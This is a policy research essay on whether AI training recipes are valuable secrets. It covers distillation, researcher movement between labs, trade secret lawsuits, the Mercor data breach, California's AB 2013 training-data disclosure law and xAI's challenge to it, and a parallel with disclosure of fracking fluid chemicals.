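### Why imitation falls short

Copying a model's answers works less well for long tasks. The copy learns from situations that the original model encountered, but a mistake may put it in a situation that none of its examples cover. According to Taboga, if the copy departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, the chance of at least one departure in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 1%, the chance is about 10% for a task of 10 steps and 63% for a task of 100.

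A model trained with RL, by contrast, practises on the situations that its own mistakes create, so it can learn to recover from them. Taboga therefore argues that imitation passes on the original model's answers but not its ability to recover. The formula is pessimistic, since a departure is not always a failure and the examples may include cases where the original model corrected itself. It fits one result from AISI, which found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow hacking tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer tasks. However, this is only one model, and AISI did not test whether distillation caused the difference.

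Similarly, Lambert thinks developers usually have to build reasoning through large-scale RL across many environments. Epoch AI concludes that developers with little compute will probably still need their own environments and their own RL runs. This supports the view that environments and graders are among the more valuable things to keep secret.

Developers can also limit the material available to copiers. Many hide or summarise the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which would be the most useful training material. Some block accounts that appear to be collecting answers automatically. Tom's Hardware suggests that such defences, together with tighter controls on chips, could widen the gap between Chinese and American models to about nine months, from three to six. If that happens, it will be hard to tell how much distillation had been narrowing the gap, because the defences and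 the chip controls came at about the same time.

### What a product gives away

Once a developer sells access to a model, competitors can find out what it does well and collect its answers for training, neither of which a summary of the recipe would let them do. By early 2025, competitors would have learned nothing new from an inspector's note that OpenAI had used RL to teach o1 to reason, but with an account they could gather thousands of worked solutions. So leaking an outline of the recipe for a model already on sale adds little to what competitors can learn from using it. The exact settings and the files can still matter, as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team's small changes to GRPO showed.

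Competitors can't learn about failed experiments from a product, however. Shlegeris believes OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up RL on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains. A competitor that knew this could have avoided an expensive disappointment. Records of failed experiments may therefore keep their value longer than descriptions of successful methods, and an inspector rarely needs to take them away.

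Unreleased work is also more sensitive. Between the reports about Q* and the release of o1, one sentence confirming that the method worked could have given competitors much of the benefit of seeing o1 up to ten months before its release.

### Copying still costs money

MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can study their competitors' products. They probably run some of those experiments to find new methods and others to adapt known methods to a different network or dataset. Access to competitors' products has therefore not removed most of the cost of research, though the spending doesn't show how much a stolen recipe would save.

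Economists have found that firms in other industries also benefit from their competitors' research, but not nearly enough to replace their own. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% increase in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2–3%. The study measures market value rather than technical progress, so it gives only a rough idea of how much AI developers learn from one another.

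Epoch AI also uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that companies have less reason to pay for research if others can use the results for free. Leading AI companies still spend heavily on research, so they presumably expect to keep some of the benefit. A short lead may be enough, since having the best model on the market for a few months can bring in a lot of revenue.

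## How much leaks through staff, suppliers and rumour?

A company that wants a competitor's method can also hire someone who worked on it. AI developers recruit heavily from one another, buy training data from the same suppliers and hear the same gossip. This happens whether or not a regulator sees a recipe, so an inspection could only add to what competitors already learn.

### Where researchers go

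The most detailed recent figures concern Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical staff. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 60% went to three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

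Zeki compiled public information in August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. The count may be too low because some people's jobs don't appear in public sources. It also leaves out managers and executives, who may know more about a company's plans than most engineers do. Zeki Data (2025) calls its dataset the most accurate of its kind, but that is Zeki's own judgement.

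In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, within a day of each other. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have now left DeepMind, though a count of people doesn't show what they knew.

DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it gained about 31 specialists in language models and multimodal systems for every 19 it lost. Zeki reports a net loss in these fields because the specialists made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of new hires. Those who left could still take DeepMind's methods to competitors, and some of those who joined presumably brought other companies' methods.

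Staff movement between AI labs can be very lopsided. Fortune (2025) cites data from the investment firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. If staff take valuable secrets with them, Anthropic has probably learned much more from these competitors than they have from it.

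High pay is weak evidence of what training secrets are worth, because a company that hires a leading researcher is paying for years of future work as well as for anything the person already knows. Fortune (2026) suggests that Shazeer and Jumper may have moved for shares in companies that were about to go public, and reports that Google gives some researchers stock options that vest early to keep them from leaving.

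### Meta's hiring drive

In early 2025 Meta was behind its main competitors. According to Fortune (2025), developers gave its Llama 4 models a lukewarm reception, and its managers held back the largest one because they doubted it improved enough on earlier models. In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data supplier Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. It then recruited researchers from its competitors for a new "superintelligence" unit.

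Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, a compilation of reported moves, lists 50 between seven leading laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026. Meta was the destination for 26 of them, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from DeepMind. Moves between the laboratories peaked in July 2025. These numbers are rough. Keenable has also published a count of 41 moves, 24 of them to Meta. The first count has 11 moves among all the laboratories in June 2025, but the second has 13 people joining Meta alone that month. Those 13 included all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. A team that moves together can probably bring more of its working habits than its members could if they joined different companies.

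Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, in April 2026, nine months after the hiring peak. The timing fits the idea that experienced recruits bring useful knowledge and can help a struggling developer recover. But Meta could also spend heavily on chips. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Meta had also bought a large stake in a data supplier and given that supplier's founder a leading role.

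Separating the effect of the people from that of the chips would require comparing Meta with a company that had the same computing power but hired nobody, or with one that hired the same people but lacked the chips. Even then it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the recruits' general skill and how much from their former employers' secrets. Meta could also have learned many of the methods its recruits knew in July 2025 from published work before Muse Spark came out, because the nine months in between are longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders.

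### How long employers try to keep secrets

Companies rarely say how long they expect a secret to last, but some of their rules suggest an answer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Nolan writes that the company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting from its research. If DeepMind is willing to publish after six months, it presumably thinks the remaining advantage is worth less by then than the recognition and goodwill it gains from publishing.

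Six months is probably too short an estimate of how long DeepMind's best methods stay private. The Financial Times also reported that the new rules made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques at all, so some may never be published. Even embargoed work stays private for longer than six months, because researchers use a method for some time before they finish a paper about it.

DeepMind's employment contracts in Britain suggest a similar range. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider that non-compete clauses often keep people who work on Gemini from joining a competitor for six months, and may keep senior researchers out for a year. Some spend that time on "garden leave", when DeepMind pays their full salary but they can't work elsewhere. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used the clauses selectively because the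 work is sensitive.

Employers may want restrictions that outlast the secrets they protect, because long restrictions discourage people from leaving and keep their skills away from competitors even when their knowledge is out of date. But British courts enforce non-competes only if they are reasonable, and garden leave is expensive. Six months of it costs the company $500,000 for a researcher who earns $1 million a year. Six to twelve months is therefore best read as a generous estimate of how long a researcher's inside knowledge stays useful.

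Noncompete clauses are unenforceable in California, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) notes that the state extended its ban in 2023 to cover agreements made elsewhere, and that some British researchers have considered moving there to escape their contracts. A Gemini researcher in California must still keep Google's secrets after she leaves, but she can join a competitor immediately, while her knowledge is still current. DeepMind's British restrictions therefore do little to protect a method that colleagues in California also know.

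Secrecy may also encourage people to leave. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's staffing position worsened at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules made the laboratory less attractive to people who want to publish. Competitors were also offering large sums then, so the timing doesn't prove this. If the researchers are right, keeping a paper private for six months can lead its author to join a competitor sooner.

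### Copied files and remembered methods

How much leaks when an employee leaves depends a great deal on whether they take files. An engineer can remember a reward rule, a rough learning rate or the fact that a promising experiment failed, but can't memorise a filtered dataset or the code of a simulated office with hundreds of tasks. Without the files, a former employee could describe how a grader works but couldn't hand over a working one. A memorised fact can still be a trade secret, but remembering it leaves no record, whereas copying files usually leaves one, such as a download log.

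xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI involved both. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, says that eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession in summer 2025. xAI accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device. Li denies wrongdoing, and OpenAI maintains that Fraiture deleted the material before he joined. The secrets that xAI listed included the architecture and training processes of its Grok models, but also data centre designs, supplier prices and product plans.

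Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She found that even if the employees had stolen something, xAI had not alleged facts tying OpenAI to the theft. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her order: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had not claimed that OpenAI received the files, used them or made the job offers conditional on them.

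In many places a former employer can argue that someone in a very similar job will inevitably use what they know. California's courts reject that argument because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. They also hold that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. Li never started at OpenAI, because xAI obtained a court order that kept him from working there and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that the order helped xAI against Li but weakened its case against OpenAI, because OpenAI could hardly have used the knowledge of someone who never worked there.

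xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, xAI argued that OpenAI wanted his knowledge because it was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that this alone didn't suggest that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential. She dismissed the case on 15 June without leave to amend again. xAI has since appealed to the Ninth Circuit, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

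The court never decided whether xAI's methods were secret or valuable, or whether Li disclosed any of them, so the ruling is weak evidence about the value of a recipe. It does show how hard it is for a company to stop its knowledge from leaking through job interviews. A candidate who says which project he spent the year on, and that it went well, has told a competitor something useful, and his old employer will usually be unable to show that he revealed more.

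Proving that a competitor used stolen material is harder still. Beck Reed Riden compares the problem with a 2019 case between two developers of self-driving cars, WeRide and AllRide, in which WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its code to AllRide. WeRide couldn't compare the two companies' code directly, but its expert testified that no one could have independently developed the abilities AllRide demonstrated ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, the only place where WeRide's code would have been useful. The court accepted this as enough for a preliminary injunction.

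The same reasoning would rarely work for language models. Developers often release models with new abilities, and competitors have reproduced major methods within months without any evidence of theft. A sudden improvement at a company that has just hired a rival's engineers could easily be its own work, so the shortage of proven cases doesn't mean that little information leaks. Lawyers quoted by Schliep (2026) expect plenty of lawsuits, because companies have few other ways to protect AI technology and are competing fiercely for engineers.

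### What insiders know that outsiders don't

Information also travels without anyone changing jobs. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much employees of leading AI companies know that well-connected outsiders don't. His median guess is that a job at one of these companies, with access to its private information, would be as useful as knowing now everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months later.

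This estimate starts from an already well-informed position. Shlegeris talks to AI company researchers all the time, and a few have told him things that seemed important and proprietary. He often hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and says that some companies track rumours about their competitors well. The 2.5 months therefore measure what is still private after rumours have spread. Someone who relied only on published papers would be further behind.

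The figure is one researcher's judgement, and he is not very sure of it. He says it is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked, but he did not run a proper survey and would like someone to do one. He also notes that companies keep some projects secret from most of their employees. He thinks a technical employee knows enough to close more than half of the gap between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive.

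More importantly, Shlegeris's estimate concerns safety. He thinks the most useful private knowledge for that purpose is about how companies train models to behave safely and how their staff respond to warning signs, and much of that would be worth little to a competitor. A competitor would most want technical advances, which he ranks as historically the least important kind of inside information for safety. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of commercial lead time.

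Rumour also spreads simple claims, such as "they got reinforcement learning to work on reasoning", much more reliably than exact settings, and it can't transfer files at all. Shlegeris thinks even rumours may stop if one company gets far enough ahead to delay its releases.

### Shared suppliers

Suppliers also see what their clients' models do badly, which became a problem for Meta's competitors when Meta acquired 49% of Scale AI in June 2025. Google was Scale's largest client. According to Verdict, citing Reuters, it spent $150 million on Scale's data in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Google began talks with other suppliers about moving the work.

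To keep its requests from Meta, Google spent only the money and time needed to switch suppliers, and nobody has published either figure. The $200 million doesn't measure how much Google wanted that secrecy, because Google would still get its data from someone else.

OpenAI's departure from Scale is less clear evidence. Soon after the deal, OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale. Three days after Fortune reported this, Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was winding the work down. Scale provided only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. heise online's *After Meta entry* relays a claim that OpenAI had made its decision several months before Meta's investment, in which case fear of Meta can't have been the original reason. Microsoft was considering a similar move.

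Some buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive environments, but an exclusive contract doesn't protect them if someone breaks into the supplier's computers. This happened in spring 2026 to Mercor, which supplied Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Next Web, a hacking group stole the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. On 27 March the group published two versions of the library that contained code for stealing passwords and keys. They were available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

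The hackers took about four terabytes of data from Mercor, according to court filings and their own claims. Roughly three terabytes were recorded video interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes were the platform's source code, and 211 gigabytes were a user database. The breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A second group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data.

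It is much less certain what the thieves learned about AI training. The Next Web says they may have obtained details of how Mercor's clients select data, label it and plan their training, though the reported breakdown of the files doesn't list such material separately. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as WIRED first reported, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. WIRED cautioned that it was unclear whether the material would help a competitor much, according to Developments Today's *Mercor breach puts AI data contractors under scrutiny as Meta pauses work*.

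The Next Web argues that losing methods is worse than losing data because competitors can replicate a dataset more easily than a training method. For reinforcement learning the opposite is probably true, since expert-written tasks and tested graders are harder to replace than the training rules. Finished tasks with their graders would have been worth more to competitors than labelling instructions. If the thieves got only the instructions, competitors would mostly have learned what Mercor's clients were working on that spring.

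Mercor survived the breach, and its valuation in November was twice that of a year earlier. This is weak evidence that its clients' secrets were safe or worthless. Developers may have kept buying from Mercor despite trusting it less, because they couldn't get enough of the data elsewhere.

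## Do AI companies' claims of secrecy hold up when someone checks them?

Competitors learn about one another's methods from products, new recruits and shared suppliers, but a regulator who wants to see part of a recipe usually has to rely on the developer's claims about how secret it is and how much harm its release would do. Outsiders have tested such claims only a few times. The best-documented test is a lawsuit that xAI brought in December 2025 against a California law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data.

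### Why a company might claim too much

Claims of secrecy are hard to check. An official would have to know both the hidden detail and what competitors already know, which the competitors also keep confidential. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that outsiders can't easily judge the value of information they haven't seen. Claiming too much also carries little risk, because a company that loses the argument usually has to disclose only what it would have disclosed anyway.

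Secrecy about training data also protects a company from copyright holders, who can sue over works used without permission but first need some reason to think the company used them. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Gray pointed to OpenAI's contracts with news organisations and suggested that lawmakers concentrate on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes. The risk of lawsuits could give a developer a strong motive to hide its training data even if the details had no competitive value.

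Some training data is also embarrassing. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, cites a 2023 Stanford study that found images of child sexual abuse in several prominent training datasets. It also says that training data often contains personal information that developers should have anonymised but didn't. A developer that had used one of these datasets would want to hide the dataset's name even if every competitor had a copy.

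### Why a broad claim can be sincere

A company can't make a detail secret again after publishing it. Suppose publishing a detail would do no harm in nineteen cases out of twenty and would cost the company $20 million in the twentieth. The average loss is $1 million per detail, so a company that can't tell the cases apart would rather withhold all twenty. Nineteen of its secrecy claims would be wrong, though made in good faith.

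Competitors can also combine details that reveal little on their own. If a developer published the size of its model in one document and the number of training tokens in another, a competitor could use both to estimate the cost of the run. For example, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. In the California case, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect, according to the newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

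This argument is sound but has no obvious limit, because almost any fact could be a piece of a larger picture. It becomes persuasive when a company can name the pieces and say what a competitor could work out from them, as in the token count example.

Trade secret law encourages broad claims too. Owners must take reasonable steps to keep a secret, so a company has reason to treat everything as confidential instead of deciding case by case. xAI tells its employees that every part of its development process is non-public. Such a policy makes a secret easier to defend in court, but it also means that the label "confidential" is weak evidence that any particular detail is valuable.

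### What California requires

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, anyone who develops a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians must post documentation about its training data on a website. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and applies again whenever the developer substantially modifies a system. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns its clients that a company that adapts someone else's model may also have to comply.

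The central requirement is a "high-level summary" that covers twelve topics. The developer must describe:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for datasets that keep changing
- whether the data includes copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information
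- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The list does not include the proportions of the data mixture, the filtering rules, the hyperparameters, the architecture or the RL environments. In the terms used earlier for levels of detail, the law requires something between a category and a summary. Hattingh gives the example that a developer with a new rule for choosing good training text could say that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

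AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal agencies, but it doesn't exempt trade secrets. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, both do. Under those laws a company can withhold a detail by calling it a secret, and the claim goes untested unless somebody challenges it. Under AB 2013 a company that wants to withhold a required detail has to persuade a court.

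### What xAI claimed

xAI made its case in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, which it filed in January 2026. It wanted the court to stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case was over. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and the methods it used to clean them, and argued that the law would give competitors a "roadmap" for reproducing its models.

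xAI argued that models differ largely because their developers have different data, and that competitors would quickly acquire any data they learned they were missing. It gave the example of legal text. Many developers would collect rulings from court websites, but some might gain an advantage by also using Justia, a legal information site, or the Government Publishing Office. Others might assemble legal briefs from non-public sources. xAI did not say that it had done any of this.

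The name of a source is most worth hiding when the source is public, useful and overlooked by competitors. Justia is open to anyone, so a competitor that had overlooked it could start collecting its pages as soon as it saw the name, but a company looking for legal text would probably find Justia anyway. A private collection of briefs, like other licensed data, would stay out of a competitor's reach even if its name were known. xAI may have some public sources that its competitors have overlooked, although most of the raw material for pretraining is well known.

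The claim about dataset size is weaker. Knowing a dataset's size might help a competitor estimate the compute behind a model. But the law lets developers give ranges for datasets that keep changing, and other developers, such as Xiaomi, publish exact figures. xAI argued that a competitor could use the size of xAI's datasets to find gaps in its own, but a total doesn't show what kind of data is missing.

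Data-cleaning methods are the best candidate for a real secret, since good filters can improve a model a lot and are hard for outsiders to see. But xAI's case is weakened because the law doesn't clearly require developers to describe these methods. xAI partly accepted that reading, since it objected to the provisions on cleaning, copyright and personal information only if they required more than a "yes" or "no".

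xAI also offered its models' benchmark results as evidence of the value of its datasets. Those results could equally reflect computing power. The regression by Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish xAI's advantage over small developers from zero, and Grok 3 used far more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reach the same level. Neither fact shows that xAI's data is ordinary, but both make its benchmark scores poor evidence that the data is special.

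Much of the motion describes how xAI protects its data. Employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, for a limited time, and the company simulates security breaches to test its defences. These precautions help meet the legal requirement of reasonable secrecy measures, but they don't show that a competitor would benefit from a summary, because a careful company would protect valuable and worthless files in much the same way.

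xAI based three constitutional arguments on these claims. It said that forcing it to publish trade secrets without compensation was an unlawful taking of property, that the law compelled it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" were too vague. It also argued that consumers would gain nothing, because they care how a model performs and lack the expertise to judge its data.

### What the judge found

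On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction because he found that xAI had not shown it would probably win the case on any of its three arguments.

xAI's trade secret claim failed because it was too general. Courts in the Ninth Circuit require a company to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry". PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets but insisted that the differences matter. However, xAI never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

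xAI could have been more specific without telling its competitors. Courts can accept sensitive details under seal, so the judge could have seen the name of an unusual source while the public saw a blank. xAI had also argued that the law was unconstitutional as applied to its own trade secrets, which made facts about its own data essential. Its failure to supply them suggests either that it had no striking example or that it preferred to argue about the whole industry. The second explanation is plausible, because a general ruling would have been worth more to xAI than one about a single dataset. The company had also filed its complaint only three days before the law took effect, so this was an early stage of the case.

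The order wasn't entirely against xAI. *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, reports that Bernal recognised the importance of datasets in AI development and accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026). He also rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue. xAI had published a limited summary and clearly didn't want to publish more, and the state would not rule out enforcement, so the threat was real.

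xAI came closest to winning on free speech. Bernal wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", though not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which governments can regulate more easily than other speech. California then had to show that the law directly advanced a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. He thought it strained belief that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he needed more evidence to decide whether the law went too far.

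One of xAI's arguments failed when its source was checked. The company claimed that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". PPC Land reports that Bernal traced the phrase to advocacy material from the California Labor Federation. It did not appear in the statute or in any legislator's statement.

xAI failed to prove its claim, but the ruling did not establish that the claim was false. Nobody outside the company compared its datasets with those of its competitors. A later stage of the case could require that comparison, because each side would then have to produce evidence.

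### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that it wanted only high-level descriptions and that xAI still had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. According to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state also said that public transparency was an important governmental interest.

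Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compared the summary to an ingredient label. It noted that xAI had already published one and "has not yet shuttered its doors", although xAI had predicted an economically devastating burden. That is only a partial reply to the prediction, because xAI said it feared that California would find the limited summary inadequate and require more, which hadn't happened.

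The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and appeared sceptical of xAI, as Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They also questioned the state, and Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

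In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), Simpson says the case could weaken transparency laws across the country, and notes that xAI sued Colorado in April over its AI law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents the opposing view, that such laws can loosen a few large companies' control over information about systems the public increasingly depends on.

xAI's case concerns publication, so neither a win nor a loss would settle how much an inspector may see in confidence. Hattingh, who doubts xAI's claim, concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of the public's needs. To show that courts recognise the value of training data, xAI cited in its motion a protective order from *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit. Courts use such orders to let the opposing side see sensitive material under restrictions, so the example better supports keeping training data from the public than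 keeping it from everyone.

### What competitors published under the same law

OpenAI and Anthropic complied with AB 2013 without going to court. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI lists four broad kinds of data: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the total in the trillions of tokens. Inflection AI, a much smaller developer, lists public, licensed and proprietary datasets in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), and says that some of the proprietary data came from distillation.

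xAI's own summary is similar. Popular AI describes it as a list of broad groups that includes public internet data and third-party material. In its motion, xAI said that this summary "does not reveal its trade secrets". The company therefore showed that it could write a summary without giving away anything it considered valuable. What remained in dispute was whether the summary was detailed enough, and the state had not said that it wasn't.

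The first training data disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic under California's statute would give a competitor almost nothing. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that they stop well short of details about individual datasets. A rival who read that OpenAI uses public, licensed, user and synthetic data would know no more than any reader of the technical press. Goodwin says that many other developers had been waiting to see what these companies would publish and will probably follow their example.

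Summaries this vague are also of limited use to the public. Popular AI explains that an illustrator might get a dataset source and a range of dates to investigate, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of individual works. The light burden of compliance is therefore weak evidence about the effects of stricter rules. If California required companies to name every dataset, xAI's argument about overlooked sources would be stronger.

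European law already requires more disclosure in some respects. In September 2026 OpenAI published a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) under the EU's AI Act, with sections on the types and quantities of training data. The summary states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. For OpenAI's previous models, outsiders had to rely on analysts such as Kourabi and Patel for this kind of information. Competitors might well have wanted to know whether OpenAI had trained a new base model, but OpenAI disclosed this to sell in Europe.

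Developers' voluntary disclosures vary even more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in December 2025, scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their models, including data, computing power and use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the researchers also changed some questions and added companies. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies revealed least about.

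IBM's score shows that a large company can publish most of what its competitors call sensitive and stay in business. It doesn't show that OpenAI or xAI could do so without harm, because IBM doesn't compete to have the most capable model and makes much of its money from other products. The index also covers matters unrelated to training recipes, such as usage policies.

### Reviewers who saw the hidden text

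A more direct test is to have someone independent read the hidden material. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models with some passages blacked out. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, read the unredacted text of one such report and concluded in October 2025 that Anthropic was, on balance, right to make the redactions.

This is the clearest case in which someone who could see the secrets agreed with the company. It is stronger evidence than the xAI ruling that redactions can be reasonable, because Bernal never saw what xAI wanted to hide. But METR needs developers' cooperation to do its work, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel over a few paragraphs. A risk report also contains much less of the recipe than a training log does, so a judgement about a report's redactions is weak evidence about a claim that covers the whole recipe.

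METR extended the approach to four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 and negotiated the redactions with them. Negotiation puts some pressure on companies to be specific, because they have to defend each deletion to someone who has read the passage. A regulator who receives only the redacted version cannot apply that pressure.

Developers have since promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who would work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. xAI can consistently sign the accord while fighting AB 2013, because auditors can keep what they see confidential, while AB 2013 requires disclosure on a public website. However,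 the accord is not legally enforceable, and a promise to admit evaluators or auditors doesn't by itself settle which training files they may open.

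## Were such claims overstated in other industries?

Few outsiders have been able to check AI companies' secrecy claims. Gas drillers and chemical manufacturers made similar claims years earlier, and American governments either overrode the claims or asked the companies to justify them. Researchers and auditors could then see how much of the predicted harm occurred and how many of the claims withstood review.

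### Gas wells in Pennsylvania

The closest parallel to a training recipe is the fluid that companies use for hydraulic fracturing, or fracking. To get gas out of shale, a drilling company (an operator) pumps millions of gallons of water and sand into a well at high pressure, which cracks the rock and props the cracks open. Chemicals make up only about 2–3% of the fluid and cost little compared with the rest of the job, but the choice of chemicals can greatly affect how much gas comes out. Engineers refine the mixture by trial and error. Operators kept their mixtures secret instead of patenting them. Fears of water pollution led states to make operators publish the ingredients, and operators objected that this would expose valuable trade secrets.

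*Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) tested that objection using a change in Pennsylvania's disclosure rules. From February 2011, operators had to report each well's chemicals to the state, but competitors found it extremely difficult to get the reports. From April 2012, operators had to disclose the chemicals publicly. The researchers obtained the early reports, partly through right-to-know requests, so they could compare recipes that competitors could easily see with recipes they couldn't. Their data cover 4,862 wells.

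They scored the similarity of every pair of wells from 0 to 1. Suppose 80% of the chemicals in one well, by concentration, also appear in a second, and 50% of those in the second appear in the first. The score is the product of the two shares divided by their sum minus their product, which here is 0.40 ÷ (1.30 − 0.40) = 0.44. Pairs of wells with different operators scored about 0.19 lower than pairs with the same operator. When the later operator could have looked up the earlier well's chemicals, the gap shrank by 0.013, or about 7%. That is consistent with copying, but the change is small, and the published margins of error don't yet account for each well appearing in thousands of pairs.

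A small average shift can still matter if some operators copy the right recipes. Fetter and colleagues therefore also scored each well on how closely its mixture resembled the most productive operators' recent mixtures. They predicted the first six months' output of an otherwise average well drilled by an operator named Hunt in the state's northeast. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on the resemblance score raised the prediction by 29%, while the same move in fluid volume raised it by 16%. Resembling good recipes that were not yet visible predicted no gain, which counts against the idea that everyone was converging on the best mixture anyway. With a finer measure of how much gas the rock contained, the effect was about two-fifths smaller but still statistically significant.

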